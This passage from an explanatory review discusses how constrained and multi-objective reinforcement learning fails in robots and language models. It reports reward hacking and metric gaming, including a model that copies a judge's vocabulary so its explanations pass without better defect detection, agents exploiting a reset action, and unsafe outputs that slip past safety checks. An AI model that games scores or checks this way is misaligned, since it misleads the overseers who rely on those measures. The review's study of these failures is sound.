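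Milosevic and colleagues show that the two criteria agree when total violations follow a particular exponential distribution. They checked this on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmarks with cost budgets. Agents for HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot came closest to that distribution. In CarButton, a driving task, the distribution did not fit, and fixed-λ versions of their other algorithm, AS-SAC, either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward. In PointGoal, a navigation task, neither algorithm met the budget of 25 after a million steps. After 3 million steps, AS-SAC had an average cost of 23.3, with a spread of 11.4.

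An agent may also still earn more by breaking a limit. With γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of termination at every step halves the long-run total, so a gait that carries this risk but more than doubles the reward per step would earn more overall. Milosevic and colleagues accept that their method discourages violations without ruling them out. For limits that a robot must never break, they suggest adding a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions.

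## Does the same failure occur when language models are trained on several rewards?

Language models can fail in a similar way, most visibly when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Developers train a language model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning to improve its responses. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The model usually receives the reward when the response is complete.

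In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Developers may want responses to be helpful, harmless, short and in a set format, so they often score these qualities separately and add the scores. Some scores come from reward models, and others from simple programs that check an answer or count tokens.

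### An easy reward crowds out a hard one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on maths problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. The smallest model earned nearly all of the length points within about 100 training steps, while its correctness at first declined.

They compared two training algorithms. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several responses to the same prompt and favours those with an above-average total reward. It divides each response's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group. GDPO, their own method, does this for each reward separately and then adds up the results. The table shows how a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, did on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

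| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both algorithms met the length target and lost accuracy, though accuracy hardly changed on the easier MATH benchmark. Hard problems may need longer solutions, so the length limit itself could have caused some of the loss.

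Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The AIME results suggest that this is because the reward still favored the trained model over the original. The model would have averaged about 0.70 points per problem before training (0.554 for correctness and 0.144 for length) and about 1.48 after GRPO. The weight on length would have to fall below about 0.06 for the original model to score higher. This estimate is rough, because the models trained on other problems and with a shorter maximum response. But it suggests that the reward itself was at fault, not only how well the models learned it.

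Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct weakens the incentive to be brief most on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, always being brief earns it an average length reward of at most 0.1 points instead of 1. This may be why the share of GDPO's responses that were overlong rose to 12.3% on AIME but only 1.4% on MATH.

A reward can also lose influence when only a few tokens determine it. A format reward may depend only on a few tags, but GDPO spreads its effect evenly over the whole response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) instead directs each reward to the tokens that matter for it. This method gave the best average performance on all three tasks and all six models tested.

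The easier reward is sometimes more useful. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), models trained on hard problems with a reward for passing static checks, which inspect code without running it, scored 67.1 on the HumanEval benchmark. Models trained on the study's semantic reward, which concerns what the code does, scored 53.9. On a second benchmark, the scores were much closer, at 15.5 and 14.9. Some combinations of rewards mainly made the output longer without making it more accurate.

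### A reward that varies more has more influence

Rewards with equal weights can still have unequal influence. If one score typically varies by 0.4 between responses and another by 0.04, the first has ten times as much effect on which responses have an above-average sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO can therefore improve one objective at the expense of the others. The paper's method rescales each reward according to its variance, and it outperformed GRPO on translation and instruction following.

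*APEX* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on four rewards: how legible the text in the image is, how much people would like the image, how free it is of distortions, and how attractive it looks. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Training | Text | Preference | Quality | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
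| Text reward only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Preference reward only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Four rewards, equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

With fixed weights, the text score levelled off near 0.88, but aesthetics still barely improved. APEX first puts the rewards on a common scale. It then sets the weights during training, based on a priority for each reward:

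priority = learning signal × freedom from conflict × room for improvement

The learning signal is a reward's share of the total gradient size, so the four shares add up to 1. The second factor falls when improving the reward would harm others. The third lies between 1 and 2 and grows with the distance between the reward's current score and the best score the researchers expect. Each reward's weight is proportional to the exponential of the reward's priority.

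This has a limited effect on the weights. If all four rewards have equally strong gradients and don't conflict, the largest weight can be at most about 1.3 times the smallest. The common scale may therefore account for much of the improvement. Without the common scale, the adaptive weights still beat fixed ones, but the three visual scores stagnated. Removing any one factor from the formula lowered a combined measure of all four scores by 10–15%.

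APEX also doesn't put unmet targets first. It uses estimates of the best achievable scores instead of targets, and it gives more weight to rewards with strong gradients. If a designer needed a text score of at least 0.85, the fixed weights would have met that target and APEX would have missed it. The results come from single training runs on one image model.

### Paying a reward only after the main requirement is met

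Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, wanted a model to solve maths problems in the user's language. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained on worked solutions in six languages. In five languages other than English, it reasoned in the requested language 99.4% of the time but often got stuck in loops. They then compared different rewards, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a language score from 0 to 1:

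- correctness only: C
- additive: 0.7C + 0.3ℓ
- gated: C · (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

With the correctness reward, the model used the requested language only 8.7% of the time. Language use was missing from the reward, and it collapsed even though it barely conflicted with correctness. This model was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the model trained with the language rewards.

The additive reward gives up to 0.3 points for a wrong answer in the right language, whereas the gated reward gives none. Li and colleagues used the additive reward first, then switched to the gated one. The final model used the requested language 99.8% of the time and rarely got stuck. However, the gated phase continued from the additive one and also changed other training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

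Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) show in *CONCUR* that a gate can still leave the primary reward at a disadvantage. They trained three models on maths, code, instruction following and writing. Each task had a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, and a length reward. The gate kept the length reward from exceeding the primary reward on failing responses.

GDPO can penalise a correct answer for being slightly too long more than it penalises a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes eight correct answers to a maths problem, and one is slightly too long. All eight get the same correctness reward, so only length separates them, and GDPO scales even a tiny difference up to the size of a large one. If the long answer's length score is just 0.01 lower, its combined score is −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

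Dropping the secondary rewards raised the smallest model's maths score from 41.3 to about 49.2, but lowered its writing score from 62.3 to about 57.0. Leng and colleagues instead adjust the secondary scores within each group. If a worse response has a higher secondary score than a better one, the method averages the two secondary scores. In the default version, responses with a perfect primary score all get the same secondary score. This version scored 48.8 on maths and 68.6 on writing.

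The result complicates the case for lexicographic ordering, which would favour the shorter of two correct answers. PAPO, another method in the comparison, has the same preference and had the lowest maths score of the seven competing methods on all three models. This may be because learning to be brief on easy problems also makes a model too brief on hard ones.

The improvement involves a trade-off, since the length scores of correct maths answers fell during training. Designers with a firm length limit might not accept this. The model that judged the writing had also supplied the training reward, and a second judge found smaller gains. Leng and colleagues add that their ordering is wrong if designers would give up a tiny amount of the primary reward for a large secondary gain.

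### When a higher score means worse text

In these examples, more of each reward is usually welcome if the other rewards don't fall. A higher score from a reward model, however, can be a warning sign. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that training a language model to maximise a reward model's score eventually makes its responses worse. For example, responses can score highly because they are wordy or contain invented details that sound expert.

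Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this question with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and variety.

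When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose at first and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results of all the runs to find the best pair of values, because the two rewards are correlated. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points, so a designer can't safely find each reward's limit in isolation. However, the pair is an estimate from the fitted surface, and no single run had reached it.

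They then used the proxy points as targets. In the best version, the model had to hit both targets exactly while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Each reward had a Lagrange multiplier that could also become negative, which penalised the model for scoring above its target.

The walking robots were not penalized for doing too well, because their constraints guarded only against too little speed or too much torque. Any extra speed was real, even if unnecessary. A reward model's score is useful only while it tracks quality, so it needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

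A version that only required minimum scores let the intent score rise past its target and performed slightly worse in the end. Both versions beat fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the targets. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced performance, so the method depends on measuring true quality at least occasionally. It is unclear how well these results apply to larger models with more than two rewards.

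### Good enough on the secondary goals

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing when a model writes a response, without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while others only have to clear a threshold. At each step, it takes ten candidate tokens, estimates how well a response continuing from each would score, and adjusts their probabilities. It uses a formula to approximate the Lagrange multipliers because searching for them at every token would take too long.

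The researchers chose a threshold for harmlessness by having GPT-4 judge responses whose scores from a reward model ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. On a set of safety-related prompts, the researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness 22.3 percentage points more often, but the weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness.

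The harmlessness requirement was modest, since SITAlign's responses had to win or tie against the unmodified model's in only half of the comparisons. The threshold also applies only on average, and some responses that scored above −12 were still harmful. Raising the threshold made responses less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness levelled off. The SITAlign paper leaves open whether satisficing prevents models from exploiting errors in the reward model.

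### How far does the comparison with robots hold?

The comparison is closest when a program can check the result. It can check whether a response stays within 4,000 tokens, much as it can check whether a simulated motor stays within its torque limit. Developers can then see an unmet target even while the total reward rises.

Helpfulness, harmlessness and beauty are harder to check than a robot's torque and speed. A simulator calculates them from the robot's movement, whereas a reward model estimates human judgement from examples. The reward model may score a harmful response above the harmlessness threshold, or give a harmless response a low score. In the second case, giving priority to the lowest score would train the language model to raise a score that is low only because the reward model is wrong.

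Most of these experiments also have no firm target for each metric. They show that one reward can crowd out another, but a lower score on one benchmark doesn't necessarily make a model unacceptable.

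## Can the targets themselves be gamed or set wrongly?

Giving priority to unmet targets helps only if the targets are right. An agent may satisfy a metric without doing what the metric was meant to measure. A limit on an average can hide severe failures, and some targets are impossible to meet.

### Meeting the metric but missing its purpose

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and to lift one leg while standing on the other. One metric was the height of the foot it was meant to lift. During training, this height was 61–69% of its target, but the trained policy never lifted the foot. Training adds random noise to an agent's actions so that it tries new movements, and the noise at the ankle tipped the foot onto its toe, raising the foot's centre of mass while it still carried about 360 newtons. Bora recommends measuring such outcomes without the noise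 and counting height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

A smooth score can also let an agent miss a target by a small amount indefinitely. Bora's robot earned exp(−error²/0.25) for matching a commanded speed. When told to stand still, it could drift at 0.2 metres per second and still earn 0.85 out of 1. The curve is almost flat near its peak, so even a slight advantage in balance made drifting worthwhile, and the robot crept forward whenever it was told to stand. A penalty proportional to the drift reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

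The same thing can happen when the score comes from a judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model system that had to identify defects and explain its findings. When a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. A separate target for precision would have stayed unmet and exposed the problem.

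### A satisfaction signal with a ceiling

Several of the methods described earlier cap each score, so an agent gains nothing by exceeding a target. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether a cap also protects a reward from exploitation. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions.

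The agent also has three needs, each between 0 and 1: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. They start at 0.5 and usually grow over time, and the matching event reduces them. The sum of their squares is called the drive, D, and at each step the agent earns

satisfaction reward = D before the step − D after it

Over an episode, these differences add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 points of satisfaction. Discounting doesn't raise this limit.

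Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent can use it once, collect the full 0.75 points and then solve the task for nearly 1 point more. On each of 200 sampled layouts per task, at least one solution earned more than any behaviour that ignored the task. The table shows how many agents learned to solve each task. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball.

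| Task | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The failed DoorKey agents acted almost at random. They often picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. In later replays, they kept their needs low and earned 93–96% of the maximum satisfaction reward, but less than half the total reward of the best solutions.

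Solving the task earns more reward, so the agents must have stalled in training. Metoyer suspects that random behaviour was already too rewarding. An agent that picks among its seven actions at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which probably keeps its needs low. The frequent satisfaction rewards may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

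In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 agents solved the task without the satisfaction reward, and all 20 solved it with the reward. Adding the reset action cut this to one. A penalty of 0.01 points per reset raised the number to three, and a penalty of 0.1 points raised it to 20.

When needs grew quickly, some agents exploited the reward without a reset action by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In replays, this kept the need to pick things up between 0.10 and 0.33 on average, while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. Yet the drive squares each need, so relieving the largest needs earns the most. Opening the door would have earned about 1 point, whereas removing a need of 0.33 earns about 0.11. A formula that favours the most neglected objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to serve it.

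Metoyer recorded 23 hypotheses before the test runs, and the results did not support 9 of them. With a penalty of 0.1 points, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep using the reset and three to solve the task. Instead, seven used it at least once per episode and all 20 solved the task. Metoyer also expected repeated key pick-ups to persist in KeyCorridor, but they disappeared during training. A formula for predicting which settings would lead to this behaviour also failed.

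All these results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter a lot because the failed agents were close to random.

### Picking the best output that passes a safety check

A target may also rely on a learned safety model, which sometimes makes mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common procedure in which a language model writes N responses, a safety model rejects any that score below a threshold, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. The procedure puts safety before reward, as a thresholded ranking does.

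Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as choosing an output that passes the learned safety model but breaks the true safety requirement. How often this happens depends on the reward model as well as on how often the safety model accepts unsafe outputs. If very high reward scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe outputs that pass than among the safe ones, the chance of choosing an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows.

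This can happen even if the safety model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the check and score higher on reward than every safe response. The procedure picks an unsafe response whenever at least one of these appears among the N candidates, which has probability

1 − 0.99ᴺ

That is about 63% for 100 responses and 99% for 500. In a simulation with a smaller gap between the scores, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

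With an actual language model, the effect was smaller and depended on the reward model. The rate rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256. When the researchers used another reward model on the same responses, with the same safety decisions, the rate fell to 6.8%. They used a separate classifier to label which responses were truly unsafe, and it can also make mistakes.

Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the accepted responses. This caps safety hacking at a level that doesn't grow with N, but it can't remove unsafe responses that were already accepted. With the second reward model, it led to more safety hacking than picking the top-scoring response (8.7% against 6.8%).

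### Limits on averages, episodes and steps

Suppose that a robot's cost may average at most 10 per episode. If the cost is 0 in half of its episodes and 20 in the other half, the robot meets the limit exactly, although half of its episodes cost twice as much as the limit. This invented example compares three ways to set the limit when each episode has ten steps:

| Behaviour | Average of at most 10 per episode | At most 10 in every episode | At most 1 on every step |
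|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 on every step | Met | Met | Met |
| Cost of 2 on half of the steps in every episode | Met | Met | Missed |
| Cost of 2 on every step in half of the episodes, otherwise 0 | Met | Missed | Missed |

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much this matters for trained agents. They calculated the average cost over all episodes and over the worst 10%. If 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the overall average is 10 and the average over the worst 10% is 100.

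Five standard constrained algorithms were tested on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the agents also exceeded the limit on overall average cost, but CPO met it on one task with an average of 19, even though its worst-tenth average was 139. Each result comes from only one to four training runs.

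Stricter methods didn't help on that task. As they penalised cost more heavily, the agents' reward fell towards zero while their worst-tenth average stayed above about 130. But on speed-limited versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods brought the worst-tenth average within the limit and kept the reward high. One was an ordinary multiplier method trained with a lower limit than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

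Their speed-limited tasks also show how a limit on every episode can leave a loophole. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the episode's total, however large the excess. A robot could therefore run as fast as its motors allow for 25 of the 1,000 steps in every episode and still meet the episode limit.

Designers can instead limit the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to limiting an average cost. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and at most 1% of episodes may contain an unsafe step. An average cost of 0.01 or less per episode guarantees that the 1% limit is met, because every unsafe episode costs at least 1. But a robot that takes 100 unsafe steps in 1% of its episodes also meets the limit, and its average cost is 1.

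Mestres and colleagues developed a training method that can enforce either kind of limit. They used it to train policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small drone, and the policies worked on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that this practical version of the method doesn't meet all the assumptions of their safety proofs.

A limit on each step is stricter because a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes. This suits a force that would break a joint. It may be too strict for motor heating, where a short burst of torque could save a robot from a fall without harm. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise that sets each action's limit partly from the remaining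 budget and time. If a robot had 4 points left for 8 steps, an even split would allow 0.5 points per step.

A limit on every episode can sometimes guarantee that an agent does the real task. In Osei's cleaning gridworld, an agent can improve its sensor score by disposing of dirt, covering it, or picking it up and never delivering it. If each covered or undelivered piece costs 1, then in every episode

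gain in sensor score = pieces disposed of + cost

If the cost can never exceed 1, an agent that gains 3 points must have disposed of at least two pieces. A limit on the average cost would guarantee this only on average. Osei proved the equation for this small world but didn't train an agent with a hard limit.

Averaging error over a robot's joints can hide one joint's failure within a single episode. Bora made the leg-lift exercise harder whenever the average joint error fell below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If one of ten joints misses by that much for 30% of the movement, it adds only 0.03 radians to the average. The exercise therefore got harder at all seven checks, even though the robot never learned to lift its foot. Bora suggests checking the largest error of any moving joint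 and whether the foot actually leaves the ground.

A summary can also be more optimistic than the target. In one of Bora's tests, the target was to withstand pushes from every direction, but the test reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. The result showed no problem even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction.

### Targets that can't be met

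Bora's leg-lift exercise had a more basic problem. The robot had to copy a series of poses written by hand. Every joint angle was within its limits, but in the lifted pose the body's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that held the pose would fall over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, and none of them taught the robot to stand on one leg. Falling carried a large penalty, so the robot earned more reward by keeping both feet on the ground and copying the rest of the pose.

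The solution was to change the pose. Each degree of sideways lean in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres, so a lean of 20 degrees reduced the gap to 0.02 metres. When Bora played back the repaired movement directly, the foot stayed off the ground throughout. But a policy that had to learn the lean from its reward leaned only 1 to 3 degrees, so an achievable target may still be hard to learn.

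Bora recommends playing back the reference movement before training and setting each target no higher than the movement achieves. One target required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lift. In the reference movement, the foot was in the air for about 30% of the lift at half size and about 59% at full size. Playback can show that a target is achievable but not that it is impossible, because a trained policy might do better than the reference.

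Targets that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. The invented walker has a torque cost of v²/4, so a torque limit of 1 allows speeds up to 2. If its designers also want a speed of at least 2.5, the walker can meet either target but not both. If each target has a Lagrange multiplier, both multipliers keep growing. With equal learning rates, the walker settles at a speed of about 2.23, where it misses both targets. Under a strict ranking, it would meet the more important target and miss the other.

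The theory behind multiplier methods often rules out this case by assumption. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes Slater's condition, which requires that one policy can meet all the limits at once with room to spare. Lowering the walker's minimum speed to 2 would make its targets compatible, but only at exactly that speed, leaving no room to spare, so the condition still wouldn't hold.

Engineers often don't know whether their targets are compatible until they train the robot. Multipliers that keep growing are a warning sign of a conflict, but not proof of one.

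### Metrics that nobody listed

Constraints do not cover a metric that their designers left out. Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. Singha also notes that CPO assumes the constraints are correct.

This happened when Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation for a humanoid whose design was based on a robot that turns with its hips. On rough ground, the humanoid then kept its waist twisted to its 45-degree limit at every step. The omitted-attribute theorem predicts this kind of drift to an extreme. Yet every logged statistic looked better than the corrected robot's, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes against 5.3%.

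Bora's remedy is to make the reward cover every joint that the policy controls. This works for joints because an engineer can list them all, but a gait can have many other side effects.

Singha's solution gives less weight to rewards that are uncertain, either because the agent's own value estimates disagree or because human raters do. This assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where there is more disagreement. But if every rater overlooks the same metric, they may agree on a faulty reward.

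*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead learns both an unwritten constraint and its limit from human preferences. This could reveal a missing metric if the people judging the robot's behaviour notice the problem. They would probably notice a twisted waist, but they might not see excessive motor strain.

Defenders of explicit targets can reply that the targets at least make failures easier to see. In an example from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has neither, and no cost is allowed. The agent relies on a learned model that wrongly predicts zero cost for both actions, so it keeps choosing the unsafe one. Each real violation raises the multiplier on the cost penalty, but this has no effect on the agent's choice because the two predicted costs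 are equal. An engineer can still see the violations and the rising multiplier, whereas the reward alone would look like success.

This reply covers only metrics that someone measures. The twisted waist violated none of the listed targets, so no multiplier increased in response.
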